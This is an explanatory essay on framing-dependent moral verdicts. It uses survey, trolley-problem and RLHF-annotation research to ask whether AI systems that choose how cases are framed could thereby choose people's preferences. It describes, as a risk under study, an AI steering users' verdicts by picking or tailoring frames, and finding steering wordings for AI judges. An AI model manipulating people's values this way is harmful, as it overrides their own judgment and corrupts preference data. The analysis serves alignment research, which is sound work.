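# Framing-dependent moral preferences as a means of AI manipulation

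## What is the worry about framing, moral verdicts and AI?

Framing is the choice of words, order, emphasis and point of comparison used to present a case. People's moral judgments sometimes change with the framing even though the facts stay the same. AI systems now frame many cases for people, both when they ask people what they want and when they explain things to them, and this could make manipulation possible. If a person would approve of a policy under one description and condemn it under another, and nothing about the person settles which answer is theirs, then whoever picks the description may in effect be picking the answer.

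### A survey question about journalists

A well-known illustration is a 1948 American survey that asked whether the United States should let Communist newspaper reporters come in and send home "the news as they see it". When this question came first, 37% said yes (some retellings give 36%). When it followed a question about whether a Communist country like Russia should let American reporters in, 73% said yes. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, trace the figures to a 1950 publication by Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley, which is probably why the survey is often dated 1950. Question order also affected answers about the American reporters, whom 90% wanted Russia to admit when that question came first and 66% when it came second.

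Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a smaller effect. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, report that roughly half of respondents favoured admitting Communist reporters when that question came first, and nearly three quarters did when it came second. The higher figure had barely changed in three decades, and the gap narrowed because the lower one rose.

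Schuman and Presser attribute this order effect to a norm of fairness. People asked about Communist reporters first answer from their feelings about communism or the Soviet Union. People who have just supported access for American reporters notice that they are deciding whether to grant the same access in return. According to Stark and colleagues, this explanation requires that respondents accept the norm, like one party better than the other, and not already have the norm in mind when they answer the first question.

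The norm only demands equal treatment, though, and one can treat both sides equally by shutting both out. Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, broke down the answers from the repeat and found signs of exactly this. Among people who would refuse the Communist reporters, 40% still wanted Russia to admit American ones if the American question had come first. If they had just refused the Communists, only 22% did. Among people who would admit the Communist reporters, nearly everyone favoured the American ones in either order. (The comparison is a little rough, as Smith points out, because the order of the questions also affects who ends up among the refusers.)

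Each respondent heard the questions in only one order, so the effect of order has to be inferred by comparing the groups. If the two groups of 1948 were alike to begin with, the answers of at least 36 people in 100 depended on the order. The real share may be higher, since some people may have moved the other way and cancelled others out, a pattern Smith found in experiments on taxes and on confidence in large companies. By the same reasoning, at most 37 in 100 would have said yes in either order, and at most 27 in 100 would have said no in either order.

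### Frames, verdicts and the systems that ask

A *frame* is a way of presenting a case that can be changed without changing the facts. Frames can differ in wording, order, emphasis or reference point (the situation against which gains and losses are measured). A *verdict* is the moral judgment a person gives when asked about the case under a particular frame. A verdict is *frame-dependent* if it changes when only the frame changes.

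AI systems encounter frame-dependent verdicts in two kinds of work, preference learning and persuasion. *Preference learning* means inferring from people's choices, ratings or answers what an AI system should aim at. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect human raters' preferences between a model's outputs and train the model to produce what the raters prefer. Every question to a rater has to be worded in some way and asked in some order, so developers face the same difficulty as pollsters. *Persuasion* means communicating with people to change what they believe, want or judge. A persuader can offer new evidence or change only the frame. An assistant may do both kinds of work in one conversation when it lays out options, asks the user which is best and treats the reply as its instructions.

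Some frames put the same facts in different words. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reports an experiment with two statements, one blaming crime on individuals more than on social conditions and the other saying the reverse. Agreeing with one should amount to disagreeing with the other, yet 59.6% agreed with the first and only 43.2% disagreed with the second. Much of that gap may come from a habit of agreeing with whatever an interviewer reads out, rather than from moral conviction. But the wording still changed the recorded answers, and a system that learns from such answers would have learned something different from each version.

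Other frames select or stress some of the facts. AAPOR, the American association of public opinion researchers, gives the example of a question that asks people whether they favour a new television transmitter if it would bring more educational opportunities to New Jersey, without mentioning any drawback. Someone who says yes to that, and no after hearing a drawback, has learned something new, so she has not contradicted herself. Selective frames may well be more persuasive, but they face the familiar objection that the speaker left something out. Frames that present all the facts are harder to object to, and the argument about AI is most troubling when it concerns them, because the person is missing no information and still gives opposite verdicts.

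Question order falls somewhere between the two. The question about American reporters gave respondents no new information about Communist reporters, but it reminded them of a comparison they could have made themselves.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital has more emergency patients than its staff can treat. Under its triage policy (the rule for who gets treatment first), the staff treat five patients and leave a sixth untreated. The hospital asks Ana for her opinion of the policy, and an AI system describes it to her. When the AI says that the policy saves five patients, while one other goes untreated and dies, Ana approves. When it says that the policy abandons one patient, who dies, while five others get treatment and live, she rejects it. Both descriptions state both outcomes, so she has not misunderstood the numbers or missed the death. "Abandons" carries a reproach and "saves" carries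 some praise, but neither word changes what the staff do, who lives or who dies.

### From contingent values to manipulable ones

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask what the "true" values were of the people in the journalist survey whose answers changed with the order of the questions. He supposes that some respondents firmly valued freedom of the press or national security, but that most were mildly attached to both, and the first question made one of them more prominent. Armstrong calls such values underdetermined. A closely related term is *indeterminate*, which describes a preference when no fact about the person settles which of the conflicting verdicts is theirs.

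Armstrong extends the point beyond surveys. When a new moral issue comes up, people try to fit it into a moral framework they already have. Often several would fit, and mood, bias or group loyalty can determine which one they use. Views on political issues that do not exist yet are even less settled. If contingent facts like these determine what people come to value, a sufficiently powerful and intelligent agent can manipulate the values by manipulating the facts. This matters most for an AI system whose task is to maximise human values, since it would have some control over what those values are.

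The designers also can't just remove the contingent influences. Armstrong argues that without some process that turns contingent facts into values, the values remain underdetermined and the system has no definite goal. Someone has to choose how to settle them, and that choice itself depends on values. He gives the example of whether people's behaviour when drunk reveals their true values. People will probably be sober when they decide whether to count those values.

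The survey supports only part of this. It shows that people's answers change with the order of the questions, but not that the respondents had no real view for those answers to get right or wrong. Tourangeau and Rasinski accept that many order effects are artifacts of measurement, but they add that some are real and lasting changes of attitude, as when an earlier question leads a person to apply a norm whose relevance they had not seen. One could therefore argue that the people who heard about American reporters first had thought harder and gave the better answer. But by the end of the interview both groups had heard both questions, and one group was much more willing than the other to admit reporters on both sides. If both groups were applying a norm of fairness, it led them to different answers, so anyone who defends the more open answer as better needs a further reason to prefer letting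 everyone in to keeping everyone out. Such a reason may exist, but the survey does not provide it.

### The argument step by step

Applied to Ana, the worry has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ana's verdict on the triage policy varies with the frame.
2. No fact about Ana makes one of the two verdicts hers and the other not.
3. The AI system chooses the frame in which Ana meets the policy, and it can predict which verdict each frame will produce.
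4. So the system chooses Ana's verdict.

A person's verdict varies with the frame only if both verdicts answer the same question and the frame causes the change. In another of Schuman and Presser's experiments, which Stark and colleagues describe, support for legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children was 12.6 percentage points lower when a question about a serious defect in the baby came first. On one explanation, respondents assumed that the interviewer would not ask the same thing twice and took the later question to exclude cases of birth defect. If so, they were answering a different question, and the answers did not conflict. That explanation is doubtful, because nobody mentioned birth defects when other researchers asked people for their reasons. Answers can also change without any change of frame. Zaller and Feldman (1992) note that only about half of people give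 the same answer when interviewers ask them the same question again. A randomised experiment can separate the effect of the frame from this instability for a group, because the instability should affect both halves of the sample alike, but one pair of answers is not enough to separate them for one person. Ana's verdict depends on the frame by stipulation, but for a real user someone would have to show that it does, or a system would have to guess from what similar people do.

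Our being unable to find a fact that settles the matter does not show that there is none. Kalton and Schuman point out that researchers can in principle check what someone says about their hourly pay against another source, but an opinion has no such outside record. Experiments that give different wordings to comparable groups can therefore show that the wordings produce different answers, but usually cannot show which wording is best. This is a limit on measurement, and Ana might still have a verdict of her own, perhaps the one she would keep after reading both descriptions side by side, or the one that follows from principles she holds firmly elsewhere. Whether facts of that sort settle anything is a separate dispute about indeterminacy.

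Whether one can object that the system got Ana wrong depends on whether she has a verdict of her own. If she does and the system draws out the other one, one can object that it misled her or recorded her view inaccurately. If she has none, that objection fails, because the system can report her answer accurately and still have determined what it would be. The argument therefore needs the premise about indeterminacy. Without it, the system still influences what Ana says, but that influence can be corrected by reference to her own view.

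The system can hardly avoid choosing a frame, since any description of the policy has some wording and some order. Predicting the frame's effect is a much more demanding requirement, and the survey literature offers mixed evidence on whether it can be done. AAPOR warns that some surveys may order their questions to lead people to a predictable response. But Tourangeau and Rasinski conclude that context effects are hard to predict and sometimes hard to reproduce. In one of their own experiments, a block of questions about the government's responsibility for services such as hospitals and roads, placed just before a question on welfare spending, lowered support for that spending, although one might have expected support to rise. Kalton and Schuman report that many experiments on question order found no effect, even with closely related questions.

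These results suggest that the effect of a frame is hard to work out from theory. They give less reason to doubt that a system could find effective frames by trying many wordings on many people and keeping the ones that work, because it could rely on a record of successes without having to explain them. Prediction also does not require intent, because a system could come to favour a frame if training rewarded the answers that the frame produced. The premise does require that the system's frame be the one that shapes the person's judgment. If Ana also hears about the policy from a nurse, a newspaper and her brother, the system has chosen only one of the frames she encounters.

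Even if all three premises hold, the system can pick only among verdicts that some frame would produce. Ana will approve of the triage policy or reject it depending on the description, so both verdicts are available. If no description would lead her to approve of turning patients away because they are poor, the system cannot get that approval through framing, however well it predicts her responses. Similarly, changing only the order of the questions in the 1948 journalist survey could not have moved people who would have given the same answer in either order. Tourangeau and Rasinski found that strongly partisan respondents seemed to judge a series of abortion questions by a fixed standard, while people with mixed views answered more flexibly. This fits Armstrong's guess that people are most changeable on the issues they have thought about least. But the set of available verdicts may change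 during a long conversation. In the journalist survey, the answer to one question became part of the frame for the next, and a system talking with Ana can ask her more than two questions.

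## How far do people's moral verdicts move when only the framing changes?

Ana is invented, but her two answers resemble a real result. In 1996, Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill asked people about the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. People were more likely to agree with pulling the lever when the experimenters described it as saving the five than when they described it as killing the one. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, points out that everyone in the experiment knew that pulling the lever would save five people and kill one, whichever description they read.

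Framing has a much larger effect in another case. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these participants, 72% chose the certain programme. Others read about the same programmes in terms of deaths: either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers have often replicated the result.

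Researchers disagree about whether the disease problem tests moral judgment. Demaree-Cotton leaves it and Petrinovich and O'Neill's experiment out of her survey of the evidence because participants chose a course of action and did not say what was right or wrong. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, count it as a moral test, reasoning that people can hardly decide what to do about other people's lives without making a moral judgment. The disagreement matters little for the worry about AI, since a system can learn from people's choices whether or not they count as moral judgments.

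A more serious objection is that the two descriptions may not state the same facts. David Mandel has argued that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. The certain programme would then look better in the first description than in the second, so changing one's choice would be reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have the same effect each time people see it. In their experiment, it had less effect on the second of two such problems, after people had answered the first in the opposite wording. They accept that some other explanation might make the change reasonable.

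### Do training and reflection help?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether professional philosophers are less affected by framing. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone answered problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's, about a disease or a nuclear accident. On the first problem they saw, 79% of the philosophers preferred the gamble when the options described how many people would die, compared with 32% when the options described how many would be saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. The philosophers' gap was slightly larger, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

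The same participants also rated trolley cases on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. In Push, someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of the boxcar, and in Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. People who saw Switch first gave it an average of 3.2, on the good side of the scale. People who had just judged Push or Drop gave it an average of 4.2, slightly on the bad side. Ratings of Push hardly changed (5.5 when it came first, 5.2 when it came second). People were also more likely to give Push and Switch the same rating when Push came first (45%) than when Switch did (24%).

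The experimenters made half of the participants wait at least 15 seconds before each answer and asked them to think of arguments on both sides and other ways to describe the case. These participants took about twice as long as the rest, but the wording and order effects did not shrink. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also did not find smaller effects among philosophers who already knew the problems, claimed expertise on them or reported having a stable opinion beforehand. Among specialists in ethics, 26% rated the paired trolley cases alike when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, a bigger difference than among the other philosophers (42% and 52%). There were few specialists, so this comparison does not show that expertise increases the order effect.

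The experiment was a weak test of reflection, because fifteen seconds, or even a minute and a half, is little time to reconsider a moral problem. Someone who returned to it over several days might settle on one answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still suspect that philosophers who have published on the trolley problem would not be swayed. But the philosophers who said they had stable opinions apparently overestimated how well those opinions would protect them, which counts against any safeguard that relies on asking people whether they have made up their minds.

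In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann then tested a wider range of framings in a large online experiment with laypeople and expert moral philosophers. In one of the five scenarios, Carl can make loud noises to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. The other scenarios adapted findings from research on decisions, such as the effects of Tversky and Kahneman's wording and of adding an irrelevant third option.

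Across the five scenarios combined, framing changed the verdicts of both laypeople and philosophers. The effect on philosophers was somewhat smaller, but not significantly so. The size of the effect varied a good deal between scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman's wording had the biggest effect, and by the stricter of two statistical tests it was the only one that affected philosophers. The saving or killing wording in the shark case affected laypeople but not philosophers. However, Horvath and Wiegmann had not corrected for testing several effects at once, and one of them conceded in a discussion of the results that the shark result would not be significant after the correction. Philosophers may therefore have some protection against simple changes of wording, but the evidence is weak.

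### A shifted average and a reversed verdict

Demaree-Cotton thinks that results like these sound worse than they are, because most judgments don't change. Haidt and Baron asked participants about a man who lies about a defect when selling his car. Among those who first read a version in which the buyer was a stranger, 88% judged it worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger, compared with 66% of those who first read a version in which the buyer was a friend. From this gap of 22 percentage points, she estimates that 78% would have given the same judgment in either order. Across the thirty statistically significant effects in her survey, the average share of unchanged judgments is 80%. Including the twelve comparisons with no significant effect raises it to about 85%.

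She also expects ordinary moral judgments to be steadier than these, because most of the experiments use strange cases with no obvious right answer, and research outside ethics suggests that framing has little effect on strongly held attitudes. Even in trolley cases, some judgments seem to change little with framing. *Order effects in moral judgment* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012) reports that 32% of participants said a man should not divert the trolley when the cases ran from most to least acceptable, and 68% said so when the order was reversed. For pushing a man off a footbridge, the figures were 76% and 80%, which is no detectable difference. Only 25 people saw each order, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the same pattern with many more participants. Someone who wanted people to disapprove of diverting the trolley could ask about pushing first,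 but nobody seems to have found an order that makes most people approve of pushing.

Framing may affect people's views about which considerations matter even less. Andow (2017), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, asked participants whether the death of a bystander counts against an action and whether saving five people counts in its favour. In two experiments, with 199 and 204 participants, he found no sign that answers depended on whether the person acting was "you" or a stranger called Abigail. Other researchers had found that this change affected verdicts. But about a quarter of people in the first experiment did not agree that causing a death counts against an action. In the second, where everyone judged two trolley cases, 17% gave inconsistent answers about whether the death counted against acting, and 20% about whether the lives saved counted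 in favour.

McDonald and colleagues did the most comprehensive meta-analysis of the evidence, covering 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. They included only experiments in which one description stressed good outcomes and the other stressed bad ones, so the meta-analysis doesn't cover order effects. They measured each effect by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. The average effect was 0.50, which psychologists usually call moderate. But small experiments with small effects were suspiciously rare, which suggests that many had gone unpublished. When McDonald and colleagues added estimates of the missing results, the average fell to 0.22.

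A figure like this measures how far the average answer moved, which can happen without anyone reversing a verdict. If everyone who thought an action slightly wrong came to think it very wrong, *d* could be large even though no one had switched between approval and disapproval. Converting *d* into reversals requires an assumption about how the answers are distributed. If they follow a bell curve of the same width in both groups, and the line between approval and disapproval lies midway between the two averages, then a *d* of 0.50 means that about 20 more people in 100 approve under one description than under the other, and a *d* of 0.22 means about 9 more. If the line lies anywhere else, the difference is smaller.

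The meta-analysis also depends heavily on one scenario, Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 116 came from the problem itself and another 91 from variations on it. Demaree-Cotton leaves these experiments out. The two surveys therefore cover largely different evidence, so it is mildly reassuring that both found differences of roughly 10 to 20 percentage points for a typical frame.

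### How many individuals switch

McDonald and colleagues object to how Demaree-Cotton uses the gap between groups to calculate the probability that a person's verdict changes. Her calculation works only if a frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. People who switch in opposite directions cancel out, as in the survey about journalists, so the gap gives only the minimum share of people who switch.

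One can work out the largest share as well. Let *p* be the share who approve under one frame and *q* the share who approve under the other. The share of people whose verdict depends on the frame is at least the difference between *p* and *q*, and at most *p* + *q* or 2 − *p* − *q*, whichever is smaller. Applied to some of the results above, and ignoring sampling error, this gives very wide ranges:

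| Verdict | Under one frame | Under the other | Fewest who could be switching | Most who could be switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the gamble (philosophers) | 79% | 32% | 47% | 89% |
| Prefers the gamble (other academics) | 83% | 43% | 40% | 74% |
| Rates Push and Switch alike | 24% | 45% | 21% | 69% |
| Lying to a friend is worse than lying to a stranger | 88% | 66% | 22% | 46% |
| Should not push the man off the footbridge | 76% | 80% | 4% | 44% |

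The upper limits are probably far too high, because they assume that as many people as possible react in opposite ways. But no experiment that shows each person only one frame can rule them out, however many people take part. The only way to see who switches is to give the same person both frames, which psychologists call a within-subject design. McDonald and colleagues found only 19 articles with within-subject designs, compared with 86 in which each person saw one frame. The average effect in the within-subject experiments was 0.67, but that figure comes from dividing by the spread of people's changes rather than the spread of their answers, so it does not show that the effects were larger than in the other experiments.

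In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four types of moral framing by giving the same people both versions of each. They argue that experiments with separate groups cannot by themselves establish the extent of framing effects, and conclude that their results strengthen the evidence against the reliability of some moral judgments. This conclusion allows that other judgments may hold steady, as the footbridge verdict seems to.

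Individuals also reverse their moral judgments when the comparison changes. *Moral preference reversals* (Sager and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with a total of 719 participants. When people judged two actions separately, they rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one person indirectly to save a few. When they judged the two side by side, the ranking reversed, even when the same people made both kinds of judgment.

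In within-subject designs, someone who recognises the second version may repeat the first answer to look consistent, which would hide a real framing effect. Seeing one frame may also weaken the effect of the next, as happened with the second disaster problem in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment. People also change their answers for no visible reason. Zaller and Feldman noted this about political surveys, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, found it when they tracked judgments over time about dilemmas where some must die to save others. *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), a summary of that work, reports no evidence that this happens because such dilemmas are unusually hard. To find out how many people switch because of a frame, an experimenter would have to compare people who see both frames with people who answer the same version twice.

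### The ratings that train AI

Developers who use RLHF face the same problem with their annotators. In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI model from 0 to 100. They chose three pairs of requests they considered equivalent and compared the two ratings from each of up to 100 annotators. In 16.7% of these comparisons, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

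Similar average ratings can hide large shifts in individual ratings. In one pair, both requests asked how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses, one on behalf of "a security researcher" and the other from someone "studying penetration testing". The average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3, so an experiment with separate groups would have found almost no difference. Yet 22.2% of the annotators changed their ratings by more than 30 points, in opposite directions that cancelled out in the average.

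It is harder to say how many of them moved because of the wording. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and others could disagree with those choices. For instance, the penetration tester asks for "detailed steps", while the security researcher promises not to exploit the weaknesses. The annotators also never rated the same PluriHarms request twice, so there is no measure of how much their ratings vary when the wording stays the same. In another dataset, PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who had rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

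Their own framing survey is too small to settle the matter, with 15 participants and two pairs of harm prompts. About 13% of participants, presumably two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more. Yet the average shift for a pair was 17.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with so few people changing a rating that much.

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They base this on a simulation in which they repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and labelled a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels drawn from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The more consistent half also gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the choice of annotators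 affects how strict the resulting standard is.

But Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much an annotator's ratings varied among requests on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, relative to how much they varied overall. Someone who rates every request about self-harm as very harmful counts as consistent. Someone who rates a question about avoiding risks differently from a request for methods may count as less consistent, although that distinction is sensible. This could partly explain why the consistent annotators looked stricter. The 18.6% therefore shows that harm labels from small panels depend on who is on the panel, but it does not measure how many labels would flip if someone reworded the prompts.

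### Choices swapped behind people's backs

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly annotators hold to their choices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. On four of the trials, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page, told them they had selected it, and asked them to explain why. They did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people did not catch any. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

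Wu changed the record of participants' choices after they had chosen under one description. The experiment shows that people often do not challenge a false account of their own judgment, so a developer cannot rely on annotators to notice when a recorded preference is wrong. It does not show that different wording would have changed their choices, because the framing stayed the same.

The result also doesn't show that participants had no preference. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the explanation fitted the response the person had originally chosen, even though a different one was on the screen. It fitted the swapped response in only 21%. Most of the other explanations were too vague to classify, and AI models did the initial sorting. Many participants seem to have remembered what they liked and paid little attention to the screen. People also notice reversals of their moral opinions more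 often than reversals of their opinions of chatbot replies. In an earlier choice-blindness experiment on moral and political attitudes, which Wu cites, participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals at the time.

Wu tested how unreliable labels affect training by swapping labels in a public dataset of 160,800 pairs of responses and training two reward models on it. A reward model learns to score responses as the annotators would, and developers use its scores to train the main AI system. With 10% of labels swapped at random, the smaller model ranked pairs only 0.9 percentage points less accurately, a drop that few developers would notice. But the average gap between its scores for better and worse responses had already shrunk, and it halved when about 16% of labels were swapped. The larger model's gap halved at about 33%.

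Which labels were wrong mattered as much as how many. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners, the smaller reward model changed its preference on 23% of test pairs. When the 30% were close calls, it changed its preference on 40%, nearly as many as the 44% from swapping half of all labels at random, which turns the whole set into noise. A frame can presumably tip the answer most easily on close calls, so errors caused by wording would do more harm than the same number spread evenly. Both reward models were small, and larger ones may be less affected.

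### Are AI judges steadier?

Developers can replace human annotators with AI models, which don't get bored and can apply the same instructions to every case. Wu tested fifteen of these models with a version of the swap, calmly telling each one that it had preferred the response it had rejected. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. These models could still read their earlier reasoning. When the conversation showed only their choice, acceptance rose significantly in four of them, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open pressure changed answers far more often than the false claim did. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but said the other response was much better, the typical model switched about 91% of the time.

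*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether framing alone changes models' decisions in moral dilemmas, triage, court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. A language model rewrote each case to favour whichever option the tested model had not picked at first, while keeping the facts unchanged. The results therefore measure how easily the tested model could be steered. On average, the decision flipped in 28.6% of cases.

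Some flips would have happened with any rewording, and Hwang and colleagues measured how many by testing a neutral paraphrase. On moral dilemmas, it flipped 12% to 14% of decisions, depending on the model. More vivid descriptions flipped hardly more than that, but retelling the story to bring out the values behind the other option flipped 33% to 43%. The value-laden retelling therefore seems to have added 20 to 30 percentage points, though it may not always have kept the facts fixed. In one of their examples, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which a reader could reasonably take to be a different post.

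The three models in the main experiment were small ones from 2024, but the same pattern appeared in larger and closed models. Remedies such as telling the models to be objective did not help, although a method that altered their internal processing reduced the flips. None of these experiments gave people and models the same framing test, so we can't tell from them which are steadier. Still, the results are good reason for a developer not to assume that an AI judge solves the problem. An AI judge does have one practical advantage: the developer can cheaply give it every case in several wordings and see which verdicts change. Anyone looking for a wording that produces the verdict they want can do the same.

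### What share of verdicts is open to steering?

A reasonable estimate is that a single ordinary change of wording or order could shift the totals on a hard moral case by 10 to 20 verdicts in 100. The meta-analysis implies a figure near the lower end after correcting for unpublished experiments, and near the upper end without that correction. Demaree-Cotton's average is also near the upper end. Framing shifts choices between a certain and a risky rescue by much more, 40 to 50 in 100, and verdicts on pushing someone off a footbridge by much less. For everyday convictions, such as that it is wrong to torture a child, the shift is probably close to zero, but this is mostly a guess because researchers have concentrated on dilemmas.

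The estimate could be too low for a system that adapts to its user. It measures the gain from using the same frame on everybody, when people who move the wrong way cancel out people who move the right way. A system that knew how each person reacts could choose a different frame for each and gain from both groups. It could also combine several frames, though Demaree-Cotton knew of no research on whether their effects add up. But some people who appear to switch are only answering erratically, so a system could not predict their answers well enough to steer them. Settling this would take repeated within-subject experiments that measure how many people respond to a given frame the same way each time.

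## When the answer moves with the frame, is there a fact about what the person prefers?

Even if experiments showed that Ana's verdict on the triage policy reliably changes with how it is described, she might still have a view of the policy that one of the descriptions obscures. The worry about AI depends on her having no such view.

### What is right and what Ana prefers

Whether the policy is right and whether Ana favours it are separate questions, and either can have an answer when the other has none. The policy might be right whatever anyone thinks of it, while Ana has no settled opinion. Or there might be no moral facts, as some philosophers believe, while Ana is firmly against the policy in everything she says and does.

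Much of the philosophical debate about framing concerns what is right. Demaree-Cotton reasons that if two verdicts on the same facts contradict each other, at least one must be mistaken, so a person whose verdict depends on the wording is unreliable about such cases. If so, Ana is a poor guide to whether the policy is right. But either verdict could still be her own view, because people hold plenty of mistaken views.

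Preference learning is about what people want, so the relevant question is whether there is a fact about what Ana prefers. A fact about what is right would not answer it. A developer who used such a fact to fill in Ana's verdict would be replacing her judgment with a moral theory, which may be defensible but is no longer learning her preferences.

### Four readings of a frame-dependent verdict

The most familiar view is that Ana has a true preference and one of the frames distorts it. Anyone who calls framing a bias and hopes to correct for it assumes this. Ghafouri and colleagues find the same view behind RLHF, where developers assume that raters have preferences, that the rating task captures them, and that combining many ratings removes the errors.

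A second reading is that Ana has no attitude to the policy and answers because someone asked. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey answers are like this. As Ghafouri and colleagues summarise his work, people asked the same political question months apart often gave answers that looked random. Later researchers added that respondents may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that results change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

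The psychologist Paul Slovic defended a third reading, on which people construct many of their preferences when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. One sign of this is that people sometimes choose one option but rate the rejected one higher. On this reading, Ana does have attitudes relevant to the policy. She cares about saving lives and about not turning patients away, and each description draws her attention to one of these concerns.

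But a constructed preference can still be determinate. Someone who has never multiplied 17 by 24 has to work out the answer, but only one answer is correct. Similarly, Ana's existing standards might support only one verdict on the policy, even if she has never thought about it. Her preference is indeterminate only if her standards permit either verdict.

The remaining reading is that Ana's change of verdict is reasonable, because the frame gives her information or a reason. In *Framing Effects*, the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie point out that two logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information. People tend to describe a generally impressive research team by its success rate and a generally poor one by its failure rate, even when the rates are the same, so a listener can learn something about the team from the speaker's choice of words. Sher and McKenzie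 have evidence of this for descriptions of a single attribute, but they leave open whether it also explains choices between certain and risky options, such as those in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem.

In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who respond to frames are picking up an implied message. In their first experiment, 597 people read a report that girls and boys do equally well at maths. Half read that girls do as well as boys, which subtly treats boys as the standard, and half read that boys do as well as girls. Everyone then had to say which sex was naturally more skilled. Among people who did not mention the comparison when asked what had influenced them, 77% chose boys after the first wording and 35% after the second. Among those who did mention it, the figures were 51% and 29%. People who scored higher on a separate test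 of recognising such implications were more likely to favour whichever sex the wording treated as the standard. The experiment shows that a frame's influence can come partly from understanding what the words suggest, but because the question was about a matter of fact, it doesn't show that moral framing works this way.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further, arguing that a change of verdict can be rational even when the person knows that both descriptions fit the same act. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon would rather obey the goddess Artemis than fail his men, and would rather fail his men than murder his daughter, although he knows that obeying Artemis means killing Iphigenia. Bermúdez thinks each description brings out a real reason, so someone who responded to only one of them would miss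 part of the problem.

### When is a verdict determinately someone's?

Sher and McKenzie agree with Bermúdez that framing effects can be rational, but in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects* they give a more general explanation. The usual objection to framing effects assumes that a rational person's preferences are *complete*: for any two options, she either prefers one or values them exactly equally. This is a demanding assumption, since it implies that there is an exact price at which she would be indifferent between a mug and the money. If preferences can be incomplete, a person may choose one option under one frame and another under a different frame without choosing something worse by her own standards.

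Preferences can be incomplete because they are imprecise, as when a mug is worth somewhere between $5 and $10 to its owner and nothing narrows the range. They can also be incomplete because the person's values conflict. Sher and McKenzie's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who is torn between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis. He ranks the options one way as a son and the other way as a citizen, and he has no higher principle that reconciles the two rankings. Ana's problem looks more like the student's than the mug owner's.

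Philosophers who study vague words have worked out what it means for a question to have no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes clear questions that we lack the means to answer from questions that are themselves incomplete. For example, no investigation will settle whether a man with slightly thinning hair is bald, because the word "bald" has no exact boundary. We could make the word precise in several ways that all respect how people use it, and he would count as bald under some and not under others. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine concludes that a sentence that could be made either true or false in this way is neither. On this approach, called supervaluationism, a sentence is true only if it is true under every admissible way of making it precise.

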